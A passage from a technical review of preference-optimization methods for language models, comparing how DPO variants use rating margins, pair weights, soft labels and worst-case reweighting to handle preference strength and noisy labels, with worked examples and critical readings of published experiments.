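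Viano and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using the ratings in UltraFeedback and having Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the models' answers with GPT-4's. Their combined methods did best in five of the six comparisons, and the probability target did best in the sixth. Distillation alone needed a learning rate one-tenth of that used for most of the other methods to work well.

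Too much trust in the ratings hurt performance when some of them were wrong. The researchers swapped the two scores in 10% or 30% of the pairs, then trained a model with another of their methods, which uses the rating difference as a target margin. When the trust setting was high, performance fell quickly as more pairs were swapped. At a quarter of that setting, the swaps made almost no difference.

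A reward difference is thus the better target when the scores come from a reliable rater and the size of the gap between them is meaningful even when it is large. Vote shares and judges' probabilities rarely meet that standard, since a handful of votes can't measure a large gap and many judges put nearly every label close to 1. A probability is a safer target for those sources, because errors among the near-certain labels then have little effect on the gradient.

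## Weights and target margins from the strength of a preference

A vote share shows how many people prefer an answer, but not by how much. A rating such as "slightly better" records the strength of the preference. Reward-model distillation and rating-based soft labels use such ratings to set a finite target for the implicit reward gap *h*. Other methods keep the hard label and use the rating as a target margin *m* or a pair weight *w*.

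### How a margin and a weight treat one pair

The two losses are

$$L_{\mathrm{margin}} = -\log\sigma(h-m), \qquad L_{\mathrm{weight}} = -w\log\sigma(h)$$

Differentiating them with respect to *h* and reversing the sign gives the gradient weights:

$$\sigma(m-h) \qquad \text{and} \qquad w\,\sigma(-h)$$

Both are positive at every finite *h*, so, unlike a soft label, both always keep widening the gap on a single pair. The name "target margin" is therefore a little misleading, because the gap keeps widening after the chosen answer leads by *m*. When the lead equals *m*, the gradient weight is 0.5, the same as in standard DPO at *h* = 0.

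Suppose annotators rate one answer "much better" than its rival, which counts as 3, and another "slightly better", which counts as 1. Using these numbers as margins or as weights gives the following gradient weights:

| Use of the rating | *h* = −3 | *h* = 0 | *h* = 3 | *h* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, much better (*m* = 3) | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Margin, slightly better (*m* = 1) | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
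| Weight, much better (*w* = 3) | 2.86 | 1.50 | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| Weight, slightly better (*w* = 1) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

Weights always make the strong preference count three times as much as the slight one. With margins, the two count almost equally while the model ranks both pairs wrongly, but the strong one counts seven times as much by *h* = 6. Weights have the most effect when the model gets strong preferences wrong, while margins keep the model training on strong preferences long after it has ranked them correctly.

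The methods also differ when a pair has many labels. If 70% of annotators prefer the first answer, multiplying all their labels by the same weight leaves the best *h* at 0.85. A margin *m* equal to the rating difference, with its sign reversed for the opposite label, adds *m* to the best *h*, so *m* = 1 raises it to 1.85.

### Llama 2's margin and its removal from Llama 3

Meta used a margin to train the helpfulness reward model for its Llama 2 chat models. Annotators marked the better answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). *Llama 2* (2023) compares two sets of margins, the larger being 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades, with no margin. The margin made the reward model more accurate on pairs with clearly different answers, and the larger set helped more.

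Margins also pushed the model's scores towards two extremes, as expected from the gradient weights, and the larger set of margins had a stronger effect. This is a drawback if developers then use the scores for reinforcement learning, which can exploit exaggerated rewards.

A year later, Meta dropped the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes this to "diminishing improvements after data scaling". A large data set may already contain much of the information that the margin adds. If annotators consistently prefer accurate answers in thousands of similar pairs, a reward model can learn to score those answers much higher without anyone rating how much better they are. Meta still removed pairs with similar answers, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero. Its decision concerned reward models at Meta's scale, so the margin may still help with smaller data sets or DPO. *The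 Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still describes it as a common extension.

Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, set margins from the reward model's own confidence instead of human ratings, to avoid the cost of annotation. They reported improvements in both reward accuracy and downstream task results.

### DPO with an offset

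Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, brought the margin to DPO. Their method, ODPO, uses the loss −log σ(*h* − *m*) with

$$m = \alpha\, f(s_c - s_r)$$

where $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, *f* is an increasing function and α sets the strength. They justify the loss by treating the Bradley–Terry model as a noisy comparison. If each answer's reward has random noise from a Gumbel distribution added to it, the chosen answer comes out ahead with probability σ(*h*), and it comes out ahead by more than *m* with probability σ(*h* − *m*). ODPO maximizes the second probability.

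In the main experiments, *f* is the natural logarithm and α is 1. A score difference of 1 then gives a margin of 0, and any smaller difference gives a negative margin. If the difference is *g*, the gradient weight at *h* = 0 is *g*/(1 + *g*), which is 0.09 for *g* = 0.1 and 0.5 for *g* = 1.

This changes how we should read the first ODPO experiment, which trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. The reward was between 0 and 0.5 for a negative review and between 1.5 and 2 for a positive one. A pair with one review of each kind therefore had a margin between 0 and 0.69, while a pair with two of the same kind had a margin of −0.69 or lower. ODPO hardly raised the target margin for clear pairs. It mainly reduced the influence of pairs in which both reviews were positive or both negative, much as GDPO does with near-ties.

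The researchers trained models with many values of β and looked for those that no other model beat on both sentiment and closeness to the reference model. ODPO produced all of these models with 5,000 pairs, 66% with 7,500 and all with 10,000. They also trained GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, to continue toxic prompts without toxicity. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, ODPO cut toxicity almost by half, while DPO barely reduced it. With 10,000, DPO nearly caught up, and ODPO's share of the best models fell to 57%. The toxicity results fit Meta's experience that strength information helps less as data grows, although a change over only 2,000 pairs could also reflect unstable training.

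For summaries of Reddit posts, the scores came from people's ratings on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 compared the ODPO and DPO summaries of 100 posts at five sampling temperatures, which control how random the output is. ODPO's win rates were 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57%. With 100 posts, the standard error is about 5 points, so only the 62% is clearly above an even split. The five results together are weak evidence of an advantage for ODPO.

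The choice of *f* affected how far the model moved from its reference. Using the raw score difference as the margin gave reviews about as positive as using the logarithm, but with a KL divergence of about 1 instead of 0.4. Raising α also increased both the reward and the divergence. A larger margin therefore has some of the same effect as a smaller β, so a fair comparison requires tuning both.

### Scaled Bradley–Terry

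*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) tested a margin and a weight on the same data. Annotators compared two answers to each prompt on a scale from "slightly better" (1) to "much better" (3), in either direction, with no option for a tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar ratings for each pair and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs where these three ratings were more than two points apart and the 22% where the average rounded to zero, which left 6,766 training pairs.

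They trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with three losses. *Regular Bradley–Terry* ignores the rating, *margin Bradley–Terry* subtracts it inside the loss as Llama 2 did, and their new *scaled Bradley–Terry* multiplies the loss by it. Scaling by 3 has the same effect on the average loss as including the pair three times. The scores below are from RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model ranks the better answer higher:

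| Loss | Trained from the language model | Trained first on helpfulness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The model trained only on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and only the scaled loss improved on that when training started from this model. But the differences are small, and the researchers chose the checkpoint with the best RewardBench score for each model. Filtering the data mattered about as much as the choice of loss. When they kept the pairs with widely spread ratings, the best scaled model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7, and using all the annotations instead of the three most similar lowered it further, to 92.3.

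They explain the advantage of scaling by comparing loss values. If annotators rate an answer "much better" and the model already puts it ahead by 1 point, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. They worry that the high margin loss could move the model away from a correct ranking. But the gradient on that pair still widens the gap, and its weight is nearly the same under both losses (0.88 for margin and 0.81 for scaled). The losses differ more on serious mistakes. If the model has the same pair in the wrong order by 3 points, the scaled loss has almost three times the gradient weight of the margin loss. They also argue, more convincingly, that annotators make fewer mistakes on strong preferences than on slight ones, so weighting by strength reduces the influence of wrong labels.

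The benefit disappeared when they used the three losses for DPO:

| DPO loss | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 8.66 | 40.4% | 52.8% |
| Margin | 8.58 | 41.1% | 52.6% |
| Scaled | 8.74 | 41.0% | 52.9% |

All three tests use a language model as the judge. The differences on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard are well within the margin of error, and all three models scored slightly lower on Arena Hard than the model they started from, which scored 55.7%. Reinforcement learning with the best scaled reward model reached 85.0%, so how the developers used the reward model mattered far more than how they included the ratings in DPO.

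Afzali and colleagues' confidence-weighted preference optimization (CW-PO) uses their confidence score, 2*p* − 1, as the weight on each pair. The score can't exceed 1, which limits the influence of a few extreme reward differences. A difference of 3 gives a weight of 0.91 and a difference of 6 gives 0.995, whereas scaling by the difference itself would double the weight. CW-PO multiplies the pair's loss by this factor, while GDPO puts the same factor inside the logistic function. At *h* = 3, a pair with a factor of 0.4 has a gradient weight of 0.02 under CW-PO and 0.09 under GDPO, so near-ties don't become relatively more important under CW-PO as training goes on.

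### Flipping, smoothing and margins by preference strength

The strength of a preference may determine whether a pair needs a larger weight, a softer label or a reversed one. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, each with the data in a different order. They defined a pair's strength as the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, averaged across the ten models. About a quarter of the pairs had a negative strength, so the rejected answer had the higher average score even after the models had trained on the label.

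The preference between two replies to a request for help with an outdoor running routine had a strength of 0.003. Both replies asked what kind of running or programme the person wanted. When someone asked for a singer's home address, the preference for a refusal over a reply that gave an address had a strength of 9.16.

To check the measure, they had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 strongest pairs, 54.4% of those with a strength near zero and only 16.4% of the 500 weakest. They then sorted the training pairs by strength, split them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each:

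| Group, from weakest to strongest | Accuracy on the validation set |
|---|---|
| Bottom 20% | Worse than chance |
| 20–40% | About 50% |
| 40–90% | Clearly above chance |
| Top 10% | Good, but not the best |

Flipping the labels on the bottom 20% of pairs made those pairs useful for training. The researchers take this as proof that most of the labels were wrong, but the test is partly circular. The bottom pairs contradict the pattern in the rest of the data, so a model trained only on them would do badly on ordinary pairs even if their labels recorded a minority view. GPT-4's disagreement with the labels is better evidence of error, though its judgments may also reflect the majority's preferences.

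On the strongest 10%, the training loss fell quickly towards zero while the validation loss rose, a sign of overfitting. An adaptive margin equal to the pair's strength helped only slightly there, because the gaps were already large. Label smoothing helped more, and the combination worked best. A strong preference can therefore call for a softer target, even when the label is almost certainly right, because the model otherwise learns superficial cues that separate the answers easily. (The published formula puts the margin outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training, presumably by mistake.)

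Adding the margin to every pair improved accuracy on the original validation set, but it didn't protect against wrong labels. Both the baseline and the margin-only model peaked at around 4,500 steps and then declined, and their accuracy fluctuated on validation sets that used GPT-4's labels. Flipping suspect labels made training more stable, with or without a margin, and so did smoothing them in combination with a margin.

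The same pattern appeared in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The language model's divergence from its reference rose rapidly late in training with the baseline and margin-only reward models, but grew steadily with the other three. This evidence suggests dealing with suspect labels before adding margins. The experiments used one model size, Llama 2 7B, and the researchers describe their evaluation as incomplete and not fully rigorous.

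### Asking which preference is stronger

Numerical ratings have a calibration problem, because one annotator's "much better" may be another's "better". Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, avoid the scale by showing an annotator two preference pairs and asking which preference is stronger. Their method, DPO-PoP, uses the gap on the weaker pair as the margin for the stronger one:

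$$L_{\mathrm{PoP}} = -\log\sigma\big(h_{\mathrm{strong}} - m\big), \qquad m = \mathrm{clip}\big(h_{\mathrm{weak}}\big)$$

If the model's gap is 1.2 on the stronger pair and 0.8 on the weaker one, the gradient weight is σ(0.8 − 1.2) = 0.40, compared with 0.23 under standard DPO. The researchers treat the margin as a constant because the model could otherwise lower the loss by reversing its preference on the weaker pair. To keep the loss from exploding, they also limit the margin to between zero and a fixed maximum and compute it with a slowly updated copy of the model.

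Only the stronger preference in each comparison receives a gradient, so the method changes weights as well as margins. With random comparisons, a preference at the 90th percentile of strength is the stronger one 90% of the time, and a preference at the 10th percentile only 10% of the time. The researchers also tried an iterative scheme that compares every preference with two weaker ones, so that slight preferences appear as often as strong ones.

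They trained Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback and used its AI-assigned scores to decide which preference was stronger. A larger reward model trained on UltraFeedback then compared the models' answers with those of standard DPO. AlpacaEval measures wins against a fixed GPT-4 baseline, adjusted for length:

| Method | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 71.2% | – | 11.7% |
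| Margin of 1 for every pair | 71.2% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Score difference as margin | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Score difference as weight | 72.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% |

Here a margin gave a clearly higher reward-model win rate than a weight did, unlike in the HelpSteer2 reward-model tests. Part of the benefit doesn't come from preference strength, because a margin of 1 for every pair already won 54.9% of comparisons. Such constant margins are common, and *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) expresses ODPO and SimPO, a method that needs no reference model, as versions of the same margin loss. To isolate the effect of preference strength, the researchers would have needed to test a constant margin equal to the average score difference.

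The iterative version ranked held-out pairs much more accurately than the random version but produced worse answers. It gained accuracy on slight preferences and lost it on strong ones. Its higher accuracy didn't depend on the annotations, since replacing them with random labels raised accuracy slightly while lowering the quality of the generated text. cDPO showed the same mismatch between accuracy and quality on Plasma Plan.

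In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1 compared preferences drawn from a sample of 5,000 and agreed with the order implied by the UltraFeedback scores 75.4% of the time. The random version won 62.2% of comparisons with standard DPO, while score margins won 56.9% and score weights won 50.7%. On AlpacaEval, the random version scored 11.1% and score margins 10.4%, a difference within the margin of error. The researchers haven't yet tested the main argument for the method, that people find these comparisons easier or more consistent than ratings.

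### Larger targets for closer pairs

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, takes the opposite approach. The method, MADPO, aims to learn more from close pairs and less from obvious ones. It trains a reward model and takes *g*, the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's, for each pair. The DPO loss on that pair then gets the weight

$$w(g) = \frac{\sigma\big(c\,g\big)}{\sigma(g)} \quad \text{if } g > -\tau, \qquad w(g) = 1 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

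The multiplier *c* is above 1 when the gap *g* is smaller than a threshold τ, and below 1 when it is larger.

Suppose *g* is 1 and *c* is 4. A label that agrees with the reward model gets a weight of 1.34, and a label that contradicts it (*g* = −1) gets 0.07. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 73% of labels would agree. Averaged over both kinds of label, these weights move the best *h* from 1 to 4, which corresponds to a 98–2 preference. A soft label would preserve the 73–27 split, whereas MADPO is designed to exaggerate it.

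For obvious pairs, the method lowers the target much less than Rho suggests. Rho states that the best *h* is *c* times the reward gap for every pair, but this overlooks the rule that fixes *w* at 1 when a label strongly contradicts the reward model. With that rule, the target for an obvious pair can't drop by more than ln 2, or about 0.69, because the weight on an agreeing label can't fall below one half. For a gap of 10, reducing *c* to zero lowers the target only to 9.3.

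The rule is meant to keep training stable. When Rho reversed strong preferences until they made up 30% of the data, the gradients grew by orders of magnitude without the rule but stayed close to those of standard DPO with it. However, the rule also creates an odd jump in how MADPO weights suspect labels. With τ = 7, a label that contradicts the reward model by 3 points has almost no weight, while one that contradicts it by 8 has full weight.

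Rho trained Qwen2.5 7B on 97,712 pairs of Reddit summaries and had Gemini 3 Flash compare the results on 1,000 posts. MADPO's wins exceeded its losses by 31–35 percentage points against standard DPO, and by 2–11 points against β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch. Rho also tested the two halves of the method separately against the untrained model:

| Method | Wins minus losses, in percentage points |
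|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 42–45 |
| Reduced weight on obvious pairs only | 48–52 |
| Larger targets for close pairs only | 80–83 |

Rho concludes that learning aggressively from close pairs matters most, but MADPO may instead work mainly by treating labels that contradict the reward model as noise. With *c* = 4, no label that agrees with the reward model gets a weight above 1.42, while many contradicting labels get weights near zero. This could affect a lot of data, since about a quarter of the labels in Wang, Zheng and colleagues' dialogues contradicted their reward models. Removing the contradicting labels without raising the other weights would show which explanation is right. Rho tested one model family and one task, and doesn't claim that MADPO is better in general.

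### Is a pair with a larger gap more useful?

A model learns from a pair only if the label is right and the model doesn't already rank the answers that way with confidence. A larger quality gap makes the label more reliable but leaves less to learn. The Bradley–Terry model gives a rough idea of the balance. If the true reward gap is *g*, the statistical information that one label provides about the scale of the rewards is

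$$g^2\,\sigma(g)\,\big(1-\sigma(g)\big)$$

This rises from 0.06 at a gap of 0.5 to a peak of 0.44 at 2.4, then falls to 0.09 at 6. By this measure, the most useful pairs have a clear but not overwhelming winner.

The experiments are mostly consistent with this. In tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, reward models learned little from near-ties, and using only the pairs with the strongest preferences didn't give the best results. Scaled Bradley–Terry improved reward models when the weights ranged only from 1 to 3 and the researchers had already removed ties. Afzali and colleagues' success with the most confident 30% of pairs also supports favoring pairs with clear gaps, although their filter may have worked by removing wrong labels.

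However, the calculation covers only the scale of the rewards, and close pairs can be the most informative about trade-offs. If annotators find a short answer and a much more detailed one almost equally good, their ratings show how much detail is worth the extra length. A comparison between a good answer and nonsense doesn't provide that information. This difference may help explain the gains from close pairs in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*.

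Weighting by strength is therefore easiest to justify when labels are noisy and the weights have a modest upper limit. With clean labels, there is less reason to play down close pairs. A fixed rating also doesn't reflect whether the model still gets a pair wrong. The scaled loss gives two pairs rated "much better" the same weight, even if the model has learned what separates the answers in only one of them.

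## Worst-case weighting of the pairs a model gets wrong

Unlike a fixed rating, the loss on a pair changes as the model learns, so several methods use it to set the pair's weight. Some give high-loss pairs more weight and others give them less, because a high loss can mean either that the pair is difficult and the model hasn't learned it yet, or that its label is wrong.

### A hard lesson or a wrong label

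Suppose a model ranks longer answers higher, while good annotators choose the more accurate ones. A training batch has four pairs. In three, the chosen answer is longer and more accurate, and the model ranks it first with a gap of *h* = 2. In the fourth, the chosen answer is shorter, and the model ranks it second, with *h* = −2. The loss is 0.13 on each of the first three pairs and 2.13 on the fourth.

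If the short answer is the accurate one, the fourth pair is a hard lesson, and it is the only pair in the batch that separates accuracy from length. If the short answer is inaccurate, the annotator made a mistake. To compare the two cases, let the gap be

$$h = a \cdot \text{length} + b \cdot \text{accuracy}$$

where each feature is 1 if it favours the chosen answer and −1 if it favours the rejected one. Before the update, *a* is 2 and *b* is 0. Adding up the gradient weights, with their signs, gives the push on *b*, which is positive if the model learns to value accuracy:

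| Weight of the fourth pair | Push on *b*, hard lesson | Push on *b*, wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1.24 | −0.52 |
| 3 | 3.00 | −2.28 |

Tripling the fourth pair's weight helps the model learn faster if the label is correct, but does more damage if it is wrong. With a wrong label and equal weights, the model still learns to prefer accurate answers, and the gap on the other three pairs settles at ln 3, or about 1.1. At triple weight the gap settles at 0, and at any higher weight the model learns to prefer inaccurate answers. Ignoring the fourth pair is safe if its label is wrong, but if the label is correct, *a* and *b* grow by the same amount and the model never corrects its mistake on that pair.

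The loss on the fourth pair is 2.13 either way, so any rule based on the loss alone gives the pair the same weight in both cases. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2020) combines both responses in one formula, with weights proportional to $e^{tL}$. A positive *t* raises the influence of high-loss examples, which can help a neglected subgroup, and a negative *t* lowers it, which protects against outliers. On simpler tasks, *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan, 2025) found that a negative *t* suppressed outliers in regression and a positive *t* helped a classifier find more examples of a rare class.

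### Training for the worst plausible data

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) usually treats high-loss pairs as hard lessons. It defines a set of plausible data distributions around the training data and minimizes the average loss on the worst of them:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{Q:\, D(Q,P)\le\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[L]$$

*P* is the distribution of the training pairs, *D* measures how far *Q* is from *P*, and the radius ρ determines the size of the set. For example, if medical questions make up 5% of the training data, the set might include distributions in which they make up 15%.

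Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, applied this idea to DPO because preferences differ between regions and groups and change over time. One of their methods, KLDPO, measures distance with the KL divergence, so the worst distribution is a reweighting of the existing pairs. To find it, give pair *i* a weight $w_i$, keep the average weight at 1, and maximize the average of $w_i L_i - \tau w_i \log w_i$. The second term penalizes unequal weights. At the maximum, the derivative $L_i - \tau(\log w_i + 1)$ is the same for every pair, which gives

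$$w_i = \frac{e^{L_i/\tau}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e^{L_j/\tau}}$$

High-loss pairs therefore gain weight, and they gain more when τ is small, which corresponds to a larger set. At τ = 1, the fourth pair in the example gets a weight of 2.84 and the others get 0.39 each.

Xu and colleagues set τ by hand, using values between 0.005 and 0.1 in their benchmark tests. At τ = 0.005, a pair whose loss is only 0.01 higher than another's gets 7.4 times the weight, so a few pairs can dominate an update.

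They trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then shifted the evaluation towards anger. DPO's performance dropped sharply, while KLDPO's stayed stable. On general benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 72–75% for instruction following with KLDPO, compared with 62% with DPO, and 22–24% in maths, compared with 3%. Its multistep reasoning score was lower with KLDPO, at 34–36% compared with 44%. The DPO baseline looks faulty, since the 8B model scored lower in maths than the 1-billion-parameter model, which scored 6–8% after DPO. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) trained the same 8B model with DPO on data labelled by the same reward model, and it scored 75.4% for instruction following and 19.5% in maths. Most of KLDPO's apparent gain may therefore come from a weak baseline.

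KLDPO's parameters are guaranteed to approach the best ones for the worst distribution in the set. The error bound shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ pairs, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for DPO, so halving it takes 16 times as many pairs instead of four times as many. Like rDPO's, the proof assumes a log-linear policy and good coverage of the features, here for every distribution in the set. Even then, the guarantee helps users only if their preferences fall within the set, and reweighting can't add a kind of prompt that the training data lack. Xu and colleagues' other method, WDPO, uses the Wasserstein distance to allow small changes to the data themselves. In practice, it penalizes a loss that changes sharply when the input changes slightly.

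Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show what happens as the set grows. They use total variation distance, under which the worst case moves a share ρ of the batch's total weight from the lowest-loss pairs to the highest-loss one. In the four-pair example, ρ = 0.2 raises the fourth pair's share from 25% to 45%, and any ρ of 0.75 or more gives it everything. They trained Gemma 2B reward models on 400,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, and they also trained the same model with DPO and tested how well it ranked pairs from MT-Bench, a different data set:

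| ρ | Reward model, RewardBench | DPO, familiar data | DPO, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 72.3% | 60.9% | 61.1% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 61.7% | 62.5% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 62.2% | 64.4% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

The reward model gained little at ρ = 0.2 and collapsed at higher values. DPO worked with a much larger uncertainty set and improved even on familiar data, where robust training should reduce accuracy somewhat. One possible reason is that concentrating on high-loss pairs makes the updates larger, as a higher learning rate would.

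None of these methods checks whether a high-loss label is correct. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists systematically wrong labels among the limitations of robust DPO and warns that the method's caution can reduce average performance.

### Dr. DPO reverses the weighting

Dr. DPO, short for "Distributionally Robustifying DPO", sounds like another worst-case method, but it lowers the weight of high-loss pairs. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, designed it to resist wrong labels without an estimate of the flip rate, which rDPO needs. The loss over *n* pairs is

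$$L_{\mathrm{Dr}} = -\beta' \log\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(\frac{\log\sigma(h_i)}{\beta'}\right)\right]$$

where β′ is a new setting, separate from DPO's β. The exponential simplifies to $\sigma(h_i)^{1/\beta'}$. Differentiating with respect to $h_i$ and reversing the sign gives, apart from the factor 1/*n*, a gradient weight of

$$w_i\,\big(1-\sigma(h_i)\big), \qquad w_i = \frac{\sigma(h_i)^{1/\beta'}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \sigma(h_j)^{1/\beta'}}$$

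Since σ(*h*) equals $e^{-L}$, where *L* is the pair's DPO loss, the pair's weight is proportional to $e^{-L/\beta'}$. This is KLDPO's formula with the opposite sign in the exponent. At β′ = 1, the fourth pair in the example gets a weight of 0.17 and the others get 1.28. If the fourth label is wrong, the push on *b* is now 0.30, in the right direction. If the label is correct, the push is 0.61, about half as strong as under standard DPO.

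The sign changes because Dr. DPO uses the distribution with the highest log-likelihood, and therefore the lowest loss. This is the most favourable case, although Wu and colleagues call it the worst. In their example, two pairs have log-likelihoods of −0.1 and −1.0. At β′ = 0.1, Dr. DPO gives them weights of about 2 and 0, so it effectively discards the pair that the model gets wrong.

Dr. DPO's theoretical guarantee has the same problem. The paper presents it as an upper bound on the loss under an ideal distribution with correct rankings, but the proof gives an upper bound on the log-likelihood, which is a lower bound on the loss. A low Dr. DPO loss therefore doesn't guarantee good performance on correctly labelled data.

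The weighting can still handle noise well in practice. The gradient weight is greatest at *h* = −ln β′, which is 0 when β′ = 1, and it falls towards zero for large gaps in either direction. As β′ grows, the method approaches standard DPO. Wu and colleagues recommend β′ = 1 by default and found that noisier data needed smaller values. At the start of training every gap is 0, so all pairs have equal weight. The model then learns the most common pattern first, and pairs that contradict it lose influence whether or not their labels are right.

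Wu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues with up to 40% of the labels flipped at random. They measured accuracy on held-out pairs, and GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the chosen answers in the data:

| Measure | Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% | 63.6% | 63.5% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Accuracy | 40% | 55.2% | 55.3% | 57.1% | 58.8% |
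| Win rate | 0% | 54.4% | 51.5% | 52.2% | 56.7% |
| Win rate | 40% | 49.0% | 45.7% | 53.5% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO did best in every row. But when the researchers flipped 40% of the labels, its win rate rose by 5 points while its accuracy fell by more than 7. Wrong labels shouldn't improve the answers, so the win rates probably vary by several points for other reasons. The accuracy results are more convincing, because Dr. DPO led at every flip rate.

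Jian and Yang compared seven methods on preferences about emotional text, changing the mix of topics, the wording of prompts and the preferences themselves. Dr. DPO ranked below standard DPO on average with both base models. On Llama 3.2 1B, its accuracy was 84.2% on familiar data, compared with 88.8% for DPO, and 85.5% when all three shifts occurred together, compared with 87.4%. WDPO beat DPO on one base model and lost to it on the other. When they flipped training labels at random instead, rDPO did best. Dr. DPO did well when they flipped a small share of the pairs with the largest reward differences. These results fit the trade-off in the four-pair example, though they measure only how small models rank pairs.

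Later work varies β′ by prompt. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, train models on questions without known answers. They sample 32 responses to each question and, at the first step, treat the most common final answer as correct. After that, they use the answer whose responses gained the most total log-probability from the previous update. They set β′ in proportion to the share of samples that agree, so a split vote leads to sharper reweighting. With Qwen2.5 3B, this scored 45.8% on one set of maths problems and 73.3% on another, compared with 42.0% and 72.3% for a constant β′. They also point out that more samples can't reveal an error that most samples share. Dr. DPO similarly can't detect a bias that most annotators share.

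### DPO-PRO and uncertainty about each preference

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the prompts and answers fixed and consider only errors in the soft label. They argue that more data reduces uncertainty about prompts and answers but not about what people prefer. Their method, DPO-PRO, replaces each soft label *p* with the worst target *p̃* that satisfies

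$$\frac{(\tilde p-p)^2}{p(1-p)} \le \rho$$

The soft-label loss with target *p̃* equals −log σ(−*h*) − *p̃h*. It is a straight line in *p̃*, so its maximum lies at one end of the allowed range:

$$\tilde p = \begin{cases}\max\!\big(0,\; p-\sqrt{\rho\,p(1-p)}\big) & \text{if } h>0\\[2pt] \min\!\big(1,\; p+\sqrt{\rho\,p(1-p)}\big) & \text{if } h<0\end{cases}$$

For *p* = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1, the target is 0.56 if the model favours the first answer and 0.84 if it favours the second. A pair that the model ranks wrongly still gets a larger update, but the target can't move by more than 0.16 at this radius. KLDPO has no such per-pair limit.

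Unless the target reaches 0 or 1, the method is equivalent to adding a penalty of $\sqrt{\rho\,p(1-p)}\,|h|$ to the soft-label loss. The penalty is largest for evenly split preferences, and it lowers the best gap:

| Soft label | Best *h*, cDPO | Best *h*, DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | Best *h*, DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.93 | 1.42 |
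| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.95 | 3.14 |

At ρ = 0.1, every label between about 0.35 and 0.65 has a best gap of zero. Kim and colleagues choose ρ by hand, but the number of votes behind a label can guide the choice. Setting ρ = 1/*n* lets the target move by the typical sampling error of a vote share based on *n* votes. This gives ρ = 0.1 for ten independent votes and 0.008 for 125.

The worst-case calculation is exact and adds almost no computation. It protects against label errors only if the true preference lies within the allowed range, and it can fall outside that range when a judge is consistently biased. With a hard label the range has zero width, and DPO-PRO becomes standard DPO. A pair with three unanimous votes therefore gets no protection, even though three votes often agree by chance. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing hard labels first.

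Jian and Yang's TPO allows for errors in hard labels. If a label can be wrong with probability up to ρ, the worst-case loss is −log σ(*h*) + ρ max(*h*, 0). This equals the cDPO loss with a flip rate of ρ when the model agrees with the label, and the standard DPO loss when it doesn't. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) extends label uncertainty to rankings of several answers and reports the most benefit when errors affect the top of the ranking.

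Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO by training Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback. A reward model supplied the soft labels, and they simulated flips by mixing each label with its reverse. The same kind of score then decided how often the trained model's answer beat the chosen one in the data:

| Simulated flips | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29.8% | 29.4% | 32.6% | 27.2% |
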